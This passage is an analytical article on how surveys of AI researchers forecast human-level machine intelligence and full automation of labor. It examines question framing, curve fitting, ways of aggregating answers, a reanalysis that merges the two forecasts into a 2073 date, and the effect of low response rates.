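The gap would be easy to understand if HLMI were about when the technology will exist and FAOL were about when employers will have adopted it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes FAOL this way, as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

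This is a misreading, since the FAOL question contains the same instruction about feasibility as the HLMI question.

The review also misdefines HLMI in one place. Its summary correctly defines HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. But where Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap, they use the definition from Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey, which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. Together, the two mistakes make the gap look like one between a fairly modest technical milestone and a complete economic transformation, but in the actual survey both events are very demanding technical milestones. Sarma and colleagues say that language models drafted most of their text and sometimes conflated distinct concepts, and that they had to correct these errors. They may have missed these two mistakes.

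Some of the survey's respondents may have misread the question in the same way. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy with no human workers, and a person answering quickly could forget the instruction about feasibility. Their dates would then include the time that firms, professional bodies and legislators need to accept the machines. The published results don't show how many respondents misread the question this way.

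### Why do occupations get later dates?

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They mention two differences between the questions that might matter: the assumption about science and the run of questions about particular jobs. AI Impacts has not published an experiment that changes either one alone, so the explanations below are untested, though the existing data make some more plausible than others.

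Only the HLMI question told respondents to leave out the risk of a major disruption to science, so FAOL should get somewhat later dates. But respondents would have to be extremely worried about such a disruption for this to explain the whole gap. By 2051 they gave HLMI a little over a 50% chance, assuming no disruption, and gave FAOL a 20% chance. Suppose that the two events are really the same and that the assumption is the only difference between the questions. If p is the chance of avoiding a major disruption, then roughly:

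p × 0.5 ≤ 0.2, so p ≤ 0.4

For the assumption about science to explain the gap, respondents would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance that something will disrupt science badly enough within 28 years to hold back AI. AI Impacts did not ask for this probability, but 60% seems far higher than a typical AI researcher would say, so the assumption probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

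The questions about particular jobs are a more promising explanation. Before they forecast FAOL, respondents said when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for it. Someone who has just written that machines won't be able to replace psychotherapists until 2150 can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. People who forecast HLMI didn't have to think of such an occupation.

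However, one result from the 2016 survey suggests that thinking about the last occupation is only part of the explanation. Respondents expected machines to master all tasks decades before they mastered the job of AI researcher, although "all tasks" includes everything an AI researcher does. The median 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away for the whole sample. For the job of AI researcher, Grace and colleagues report medians of 80 years for people who took their first degree in Europe, 124 for North America and 109 for Asia. In the 2023 questionnaire, the question about AI researchers came before the request to think of one of the last occupations. If the order was the same in 2016, that request can't have caused the late dates for AI researchers.

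Respondents expected the other three jobs to be automated much sooner, with surgeons taking 31 to 46 years and retail salespeople 10 to 20. So asking about an occupation doesn't always produce a distant date. Respondents seem to have thought their own profession was especially hard to automate, and those who forecast HLMI seem not to have taken that difficulty into account.

This would make sense if "every task" and "all occupations" bring different things to mind. AI researchers usually test their systems on short, well-defined tasks, such as translating a passage or recognising an object, and have watched machines master one after another, so "every task" may sound like more of the same. An occupation is more likely to make people think of long projects, awkward customers and unexpected problems. If this is right, either the HLMI group overlooked much of what "every task" covers or the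 FAOL group overestimated how hard jobs are to automate, but the survey results don't show which.

Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that individual FAOL respondents gave for 2080 and 2100, and found many near zero and many others near 100%. The HLMI answers are not strongly split at any point. The split in the FAOL answers could have arisen because some people took the question to be about technology and others took it to be about society, or because everyone understood the question but disagreed about the hardest jobs.

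### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

The second experiment changes only the form of the answer. Some respondents name the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening (fixed probabilities), while others give its probability by set years (fixed years). AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one format for the whole survey.

Both formats ask for points on the same cumulative curve. If someone thinks that HLMI will have a 50% chance of existing in 20 years, they should write "20 years" on one form and "50%" on the other. Two large random groups should therefore arrive at about the same date, but they don't:

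| Survey | 50% date with fixed probabilities | 50% date with fixed years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2054 | 2068 | 14 years |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2050 | 2070 | 20 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 years |

The dates for 2016 and 2019 appear in Roser's article for Our World in Data, and those for 2016 are approximate because Roser's team read them off a chart. In 2023, one group expected HLMI in 17 years and the other in 34.

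Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect with a regression that adjusts for differences between the groups in gender, region and other characteristics. They report that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, but the correct figure is 43%. Their coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, and e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, so timelines were 57% as long. They also warn that none of the significant results in their regressions would remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made. The 2019 result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

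AI Impacts (2017) also found the effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, while preparing the 2016 survey. AI Impacts wrote at the time that it had not seen this bias elsewhere, but Grace and colleagues cite earlier forecasting research that documented differences between the two formats.

The wording also affects forecasts for individual jobs. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Adamczewski found that about 85% of those who answered the fixed-probabilities question expected machines to reach a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

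The format may even affect whether forecasts seem to move earlier or later. One example is the 14-year delay among the 49 people who forecast HLMI in both 2016 and 2019, each using the same format both times. Among the 27 people given fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI changed little, from 47 years to 40. Among the 22 given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups separately and found a significant change only in the fixed-years group. The groups are so small that the contrast could be luck, but the apparent 14-year delay seems to have come from the people given fixed years.

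The format also helps explain why the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a date 17 years earlier than the 2019 survey for AI that can do about 90% of tasks. The 2018 survey used only fixed probabilities. The people who answered in that format in 2019 gave 2050, ten years earlier than the 2019 sample as a whole, so comparing only answers in the same format reduces the gap to seven years.

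### Four versions of the same question

Combining the two experiments gives four versions of the question about human-level AI. The table shows the median answer to each version in 2023, which Adamczewski published before fitting any curves.

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
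| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

People asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving said 2043, 20 years away. Those asked instead for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years gave 30%, and their median answer didn't reach 50% until 40 years, in 2063.

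The group asked when FAOL would reach fixed probabilities put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70 years. A straight line between those answers gives a chance of about 23% after 50 years. That is more than twice the median of 10% from the group asked how likely FAOL was within 50 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date more than changing the question's format does. With fixed probabilities, asking about occupations moves the 50% date by 50 years, while changing the format moves the HLMI date by 20. The occupation answers are much later in both formats, so the format didn't create that gap.

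The raw answers show that the 69-year gap between the published dates comes partly from how the dates were calculated. The published FAOL date includes the fixed-years answers, and most of those respondents gave probabilities far below 50% even for the last year on the form. Analysts therefore have to extend the curves well past the respondents' answers to reach 50%.

Someone could accurately report from this one survey that the typical AI researcher sees an even chance of human-level AI within 20 years, or that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance within 50 years. Each figure comes from one cell in the table. The second is especially relevant to Roser's fifty-year sentence, because 50 years after the survey is 2073. Only the fixed-years version of FAOL asked researchers directly about that year, and their median answer was 10%, not 50%.

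Readers are much more likely to come across the earlier HLMI dates than the later FAOL dates. Adamczewski found that other people have reported the HLMI results far more widely, although AI Impacts gives both equal prominence.

### Why would naming the years make the forecast later?

One possible explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the numbers in a question. A person who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as a hint about the sensible range and give probabilities that rise gently across it. Seeing 10%, 50% and 90% instead suggests that the event will become 90% likely at some point, so the person only has to decide when. Respondents could write "never", and a few did, but nothing in the question suggests that answer. With fixed years, someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive can just give three low probabilities.

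A survey could easily test whether the years act as anchors by offering 5, 10 and 20 years to some respondents and 20, 50 and 100 to others, then checking whether the second group's curve was later. Neither AI Impacts nor Zhang and colleagues did this.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about nearer milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, using horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years instead of the 10, 20 and 50 used in 2016. Forecasts moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. The shorter horizons may have anchored respondents to earlier dates, but three years of progress in AI could also explain the shift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change for novels. The team also changed the definition of a milestone from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", so the comparison can't show whether the shorter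 horizons caused the shift.

### What do the framing effects say about the forecasts?

Someone with a settled view of when AI will match people should give the same date however the question is worded. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that framing effects count against the accuracy of their own results, because if seemingly unimportant changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to a particular question may not be an accurate guide.

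Many respondents may have had no forecast before they opened the survey, and formed one based on how the question was worded. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. The rest may still have had an opinion, but probably not one precise enough to stay the same when the wording changed.

A larger sample would make the average answer more precise, but it wouldn't remove the bias caused by the question's wording. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. This is true when some people guess too early and others too late, so their errors cancel out. A framing effect pushes everybody who sees the question in the same direction, so the errors it causes don't cancel out.

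The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite comes from *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI, including the risk of human extinction. The estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they asked the question. People gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

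Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers know the subject and have quantitative training, so they may be less easily swayed than the public. They also looked at respondents who had thought more about AI risk and so had more practice with small probabilities. These respondents gave a higher chance of extremely bad outcomes, though they should have given a lower one if inexperience were inflating the estimates.

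This answer is reasonable for extinction risk. The 2023 survey put three different questions about human extinction to separate groups, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues concede that example odds might affect their respondents too. The answer is less convincing for dates, because the wording moved the same researchers' timelines by decades despite their knowledge and training.

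Wording changes the dates much less than it changes estimates of small probabilities, which can differ by a factor of a million because 1% and one in a million may both just feel "very unlikely". In 2023 the predicted wait for human-level AI differed by a factor of two between the question formats and by a factor of about four between HLMI and FAOL. Those differences are still too large for anyone who needs to know which decade to plan for.

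Grace and colleagues defend surveying AI researchers more broadly by arguing that no established method exists for making these forecasts well. AI researchers know the technology and have seen how it progresses, so they are among the people best placed to make an informed guess. Grace and colleagues recommend combining their answers with other evidence, such as past trends, economic models and the judgments of professional forecasters. This is a good reason to keep asking researchers, but it doesn't justify quoting one of their dates without the question they were asked.

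The surveys are more reliable for measuring changes in forecasts than for giving exact dates. If a certain wording always makes forecasts too late by a similar amount, the error largely cancels out when comparing two surveys that used it. For example, the shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL among respondents given fixed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues also consider the direction of the change robust and the exact dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods. But wording can affect trends too, as the HLMI and FAOL dates did not move together between 2016 and 2022.

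If analysts knew which format was more accurate, they could ignore the other. Earlier surveys of human-level AI used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting have used fixed years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research on which works better, and Zhang and colleagues called for studies of why the formats produce different dates and how accurate each one is. AI Impacts averages the two, but there is no particular reason to think that the true date lies between them. Respondents used the same two formats to forecast when AI would be able to do dozens of nearer tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. As machines become able to do these tasks, researchers should be able to check which group's forecasts were closer.

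## How are hundreds of answers turned into one date?

AI Impacts calculated the HLMI date of 2047 from the answers of 1,714 people, using nearly the same method it has used since 2016. The method is to clean the answers, fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Other analysts could reasonably have made different choices at each step. Adamczewski tried many of the alternatives on the 2023 data. Some hardly changed the date, but one accounts for most of a 26-year shift.

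### Cleaning the answers

The 2023 respondents gave 17,793 answers about the timing of HLMI, FAOL and particular jobs and tasks. Each answer should contain three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of the answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave lower probabilities for later years. Someone who writes 50% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 20% for 40 years has probably split 100% between three periods instead of giving running totals. If someone made this mistake once, the team also dropped their other answers that added up to 100%.

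Grace and colleagues corrected some mistakes instead of discarding the answers. If a respondent wrote "2033" in a box for the number of years, they changed it to 10. They also changed "never" to 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number that any other respondent gave. They report that the exact number made no difference to their results, which is true of their method but would not be true of every method.

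### Fitting a curve to three points

AI Impacts represents each person's forecast by a gamma distribution. Its cumulative curve is:

F(t; k, θ) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale, θ, stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. If the shape, k, is low, the curve starts rising early and levels off gradually, while a high k makes it start slowly and then climb more sharply.

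If a person gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The sum is rarely zero because a curve with only two adjustable numbers has to fit three answers. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The table compares these answers with two gamma curves that both pass through the 50% point.

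| | 10 years | 30 years | 80 years | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | – |
| Gamma curve with k = 1, θ = 43.3 | 21% | 50% | 84% | 0.0146 |
| Gamma curve with k = 2, θ = 17.9 | 11% | 50% | 94% | 0.0015 |

The second curve is much closer but too high at 80 years. Lowering k would bring that figure down to 90% but push the first figure further above 10%. No gamma curve passes through all three points.

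The misfit in this example is small. Adamczewski found much worse ones and traced them to the sum of squares, which counts a gap of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is about the same as for a curve that gives 60% instead of 50%, but the curve cuts the respondent's chance of a longer wait from one in ten to two in ten thousand. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the least-squares method tends to match two and fit the third poorly.

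A different loss function, which is the rule for measuring misfit, avoids this. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, where qᵢ is the curve's probability at the point i:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

This penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not. Adamczewski also tried other standard families of curves, and a more flexible kind that passes exactly through all three points. (The mathematics of the flexible curves is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.)

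This work hardly changed the combined forecast. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that averaging dilutes individual errors. Replacing 90% with 99.98% adds ten percentage points to one person's curve, but if 15% of respondents had an error that large in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points. In the examples Adamczewski examined, the abandoned point was always the 10% or 90% one, so the errors had little effect on the 50% date.

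### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts then takes the mean of all n curves in each year:

M(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The 50% date is the year in which M(t), the average of the respondents' forecasts, reaches 0.5. Statisticians call this average a mixture. It gives the same probability as picking one respondent at random and adopting that person's forecast, so it suits someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which.

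The average includes both question formats. In 2023, 875 of the usable HLMI answers came from people given fixed probabilities and 837 from people given fixed years, so the formats have nearly equal weight.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

The mean is only one way to combine forecasts. Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI arriving by 2035 at 30%, 2% and 0.1%. The mean is 10.7%, while the median, the middle answer, is 2%.

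A third method, which some forecasters prefer, is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 0.429, 0.0204 and 0.0010. The method multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = G/(1 + G)

For the three experts, G is 0.0206 and the combined probability is about 2%, which is close to the median only because of the numbers in this example. The next table shows the effect of changing one expert's answer at a time.

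| The three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 2%, 0.1% | 10.7% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 90%, 2%, 0.1% | 30.7% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 30%, 2%, 0.001% | 10.7% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 30%, 2%, 0% | 10.7% | 2% | 0% |

When all the probabilities are low, the mean depends mostly on the highest one. The mean barely changes if the most doubtful expert says one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, although these are very different opinions. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds by a factor of nearly five. This sensitivity helps if the expert has good reasons for such a low number, but hurts if the expert is just overconfident. The median stays at 2% throughout because none of the changes affects the middle answer.

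The last row shows why Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the combined result 0%, whatever everyone else answered. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. Many survey respondents gave exactly these answers, and in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values.

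One remedy is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. Adamczewski found that the result depends heavily on the limits chosen, and rejected the method for a headline figure. The experiment also gave an idea of how much information the mean loses. The mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%, which amounts to trusting no forecast outside that range. Adamczewski thinks this is too strict for a survey that asked half its respondents for the years of 10% and 90% probability.

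### Why not average the years?

A few very late answers can pull the average of everyone's 50% dates far into the future, as happened in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

In the raw HLMI answers, the median wait among people who named a year for a 90% chance was 50 years, and the mean was about 457,000 years. The team entered "never" as 100 million years, so four such answers out of 875 would be enough to produce that mean (4 × 100,000,000/875 is about 457,000). If the team had entered "never" as a billion years, the mean would have been about ten times as large.

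Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no answer can be below 0% or above 100%. If one of 1,714 respondents answers "never", their curve is close to zero in every relevant year and lowers the average by at most 0.06 percentage points. The geometric mean of years is less sensitive to huge numbers, but Adamczewski found that it had similar difficulties to the geometric mean of odds.

The median of the years does work, and it gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. If three experts' 50% dates are 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median date is 2060. In that year the first expert's probability is above 50%, the second's is exactly 50% and the third's is below 50%, so the median probability is also 50%. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) had already shown that it holds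 under certain conditions. Adamczewski saw this convenient property as the only reason to prefer the median and still considered the mean a reasonable option.

### How much does the median change?

Choosing the median instead of the mean affects the early and late parts of the forecast more than the 50% date. Three invented experts show why:

| Year | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
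| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| 2040 | 80% | 30% | 1% | 37% | 30% |
| 2050 | 95% | 60% | 4% | 53% | 60% |
| 2060 | 99% | 85% | 8% | 64% | 85% |
| 2100 | 100% | 99% | 20% | 73% | 99% |

If we draw straight lines between the rows, the mean reaches 50% in about 2048 and the median in about 2047. But in 2030 the mean is three times the median, because A is confident of an early arrival. By 2100 the median is 99% but the mean is only 73%, because C remains doubtful.

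In the answers about HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. The median curve is therefore steeper and suggests more certainty about the timing. It doesn't reflect the doubts of a minority, which keep the mean curve low for centuries. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts puts the mean HLMI curve's 90% date at 2186, 139 years after its 50% date. The FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

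The year 2843 depends heavily on how the gamma formula extends the curves of people who thought FAOL very unlikely within 50 years, so it isn't a considered forecast of events in the twenty-ninth century.

### The merged date of 2073

Adamczewski's biggest change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. The HLMI question had more answers, so Adamczewski drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two questions had equal weight. Each FAOL respondent therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as an HLMI respondent. The combined forecast uses the flexible curves and the median.

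| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean, as first published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean, recalculated by the published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL. Adamczewski's code gives 2110.)

The merged forecast's 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date, and nearly all of this difference comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL answers. Adamczewski reports that the new method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each question separately. Using the median matters more for the 80% date, which is seven years earlier in the merged forecast than in the original HLMI forecast. Half of the merged forecast's weight comes from the much later FAOL answers, which could not have moved the date earlier, so the median must be responsible.

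Adamczewski's date matches the 2073 that people get from Roser's article by coincidence, so neither figure is evidence for the other. Giving the FAOL answers less weight would have changed Adamczewski's date.

Adamczewski suggests replacing 2073 with a short summary: experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This is still a simplification, because no respondent answered a question about either year.

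### Should the two questions be merged?

One argument for merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is that both should have the same date if people take the definitions literally. AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although these also give very different dates. Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects in principle to combining answers to different wordings should also want those two formats kept separate.

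The other argument, from Adamczewski, is that readers will probably remember a single figure whatever the researchers do, and it would be better for that figure to come from all the answers than from the half that suits the person quoting it. Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but the imbalance is large. The headline of a PYMNTS news article, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, also gives only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, though the article's opening mentions full automation of labor as well.

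The case against merging is that the two questions may measure different things, a possibility that Grace and colleagues leave open. If some respondents took FAOL to include the time society needs to adopt the machines, merging would combine a forecast about technology with one about the economy. The result would be hard to interpret because no respondent was forecasting that combination.

A median can also be unstable when it combines two groups whose answers are far apart. If 100 people answer 2045 and another 100 answer 2115, every year in between has half the answers on each side, and one more answer could move the median to 2045 or 2115. The real answers overlap enough to prevent such a large jump. Among people given fixed probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance range from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. Still, 2073 is well after the typical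 HLMI date and well before the typical FAOL date, and its position between them depends on the decision to weight the questions equally.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and thinks the separate results should remain available. That seems right. The merged forecast is reasonable for a reader who wants a single figure and has no view about which question is better. A reader who mainly wants to know when the technology will be feasible learns more from both dates, because the gap shows how unsettled the respondents' views were. Selective quotation is a problem, but researchers could also address it by always printing the two dates together.

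Grilo (2025) drew a stronger conclusion in the title of a forum post that shared the reanalysis, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* The title is fair for people who had heard only about HLMI. But Adamczewski used the same answers as Grace and colleagues, who had already published the later FAOL date, so the reanalysis is not evidence that researchers had become more cautious.

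AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's reanalysis, and the organisation plans to use its code for future surveys. The old analysis was hard for outsiders to repeat because its notebooks had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. The journal version of the 2023 survey, published in October 2025, still used the gamma curves, the mean and the two separate dates.

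### Why a narrow band doesn't mean agreement

AI Impacts draws a 95% confidence band around its average curve. In 2016, Grace and colleagues calculated this band by bootstrapping. They randomly drew a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times, and the band for each year covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

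The band shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same population had replied. Its width depends on the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual answers and n is the number of respondents. Suppose half of 1,714 respondents give HLMI a 0% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half give it 100%. The average is 50%, s is 50 percentage points, and the standard error is 50/√1714, or about 1.2 points. The 95% band extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 48% to 52%, even though every answer was 0% or 100%.

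If only 461 people had answered, as in 2022, the same split of opinion would give a wider band, from about 45% to 55%.

Adamczewski thinks the researchers who ran the surveys understood this well but that casual readers may not have. The charts in the reanalysis replace the confidence band with a shaded area covering the middle half of the individual curves. For 2103, the shaded area runs from 25% to 100%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

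One reader of Grilo's post objected to the upper figure, saying that people 100% sure of automation by 2103 can't really be experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. Some may well be, but the curves also partly explain the figure. If a respondent gives a 90% chance within 30 years, a gamma curve of shape 1 reaches 99.8% by 2103, which rounds to 100% even though the respondent never claimed to be certain.

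Wide disagreement limits how accurate the individual forecasts can be, because at most a few of them can be close to the truth. Katja Grace makes this point in the AI Impacts FAQ, and adds that it doesn't settle whether the combined forecast is good. The confidence band doesn't settle that either, because it accounts for chance in who replied but not for errors the respondents share or for the analyst's choice of method. Merging the two questions moved the 50% date by more than two decades without changing anyone's answer, and the narrow band around the HLMI curve doesn't reflect that possibility.

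## Does it matter which experts answer?

A survey's confidence band assumes that the organisers invited the right people and that those who replied think much like those who didn't. Either assumption could be wrong. The 2023 survey went only to published researchers, and 85% of them did not take part.

### Who counts as an expert?

Most large surveys treat anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from one year's publications and found email addresses for 92% of them. This rule stops the organisers from picking people whose views they already know. But it gives a student who helped with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it misses company engineers who don't publish their work.

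Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead approached people at random at conferences. This reached some attendees who don't publish, but also a few who worked in sales, human resources or journalism. The team left seven such people out of its statistical analysis. Müller and Bostrom's list of the hundred most-cited authors favors established researchers, because citations take years to build up. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes this group as older than the average academic.

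These methods include economists and professional forecasters only by chance, even though HLMI is partly an economic concept because it requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

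The choice of group can change the date considerably. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group gave early forecasts, as did attendees of the conference on human-level AI in the 2018 survey. After adjusting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these attendees expected the wait for AI that can do 99% of human tasks to be about 46% shorter than people at the two general conferences did. They would typically have said 27 years where the others said 50.

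People outside the field can give even earlier dates. When Toby Walsh surveyed AI and robotics researchers in 2017, 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program also answered. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years before the researchers' dates. These readers were presumably more interested in AI than most of the public.

### How much does a low response rate matter?

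Müller and Bostrom got answers from 31% of the people they invited, and about 40% of those who gave Gruetzemacher and colleagues an email address completed the survey. The larger surveys had lower response rates of 20% in 2019, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues argue that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

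Other recent surveys of AI researchers had lower response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a rate of 6.2% among authors from leading machine learning conferences. *Visions, values, voices* (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which had a response rate of 4%, according to Katja Grace.

A low rate does not make a result wrong by itself. Suppose a share r of the invited people reply. They give HLMI an average probability A of arriving by a certain year, and the people who don't reply would have given B. The survey's error is then:

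A − [rA + (1 − r)B] = (1 − r)(A − B)

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the non-respondents would have said 40%, the survey's figure is 8.5 percentage points too high at a response rate of 15%, and would be 9.6 points too high at a rate of 4%. As long as most people don't reply, the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' answers matters far more than the response rate. A 4% response rate is worrying mainly because the few who reply may be unusually keen on the subject.

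AI Impacts tried to get responses from people who weren't especially keen. It first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts then offered the payment to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited person, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

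The 2019 survey had a similar bias towards junior academics. Zhang and colleagues found that a third of respondents were studying for a doctorate, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey, had suspected such a bias. She told Scientific American that these surveys tend to attract junior people, who get less email and are "keen to have their voices heard".

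### Do people interested in advanced AI reply more often?

The more serious criticism is that people who take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics refuse, the published dates will be too early.

Müller and Bostrom's response rates fit this criticism. They were 65% for people from the AGI conferences, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for members of the Greek AI association. But Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI conferences, so knowing who sent the survey may also have made people from those conferences more likely to respond.

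The 2018 survey doesn't show the same pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that people from the conference on human-level AI completed the survey more often than the others, at 50.6% compared with 37.5%. But by their own counts, the completion rate was lower at that conference, at 37.5% (45 of 120 people), than at the other two, at 41.6% (119 of 286).

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer, but only three did. Two gave earlier dates than was typical of their group, and one gave a later date than the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* rightly treats this as too little evidence to judge confidently, and people like Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

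Grace replied to the criticism of ESPAI in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. Grace mostly defended the survey's estimates of AI risk, which critics had attacked more than its dates. The strongest argument is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 5% to human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. People worried about AI therefore can't be the reason the median is that high. Grace does not report the same check for dates.

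Some of Grace's other arguments apply to both. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left because they disliked what they saw. Even for the most-skipped question, about when AI could do an AI researcher's job, 90% of those who saw it answered. However, another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything.

The vague invitation makes selection bias less of a concern for the risk estimates than for the dates. It didn't mention danger, so people worried about extinction had no obvious reason to reply. But it did say the survey was about the future of AI, which would appeal to people who enjoy thinking about the subject and might put off those who consider it idle speculation.

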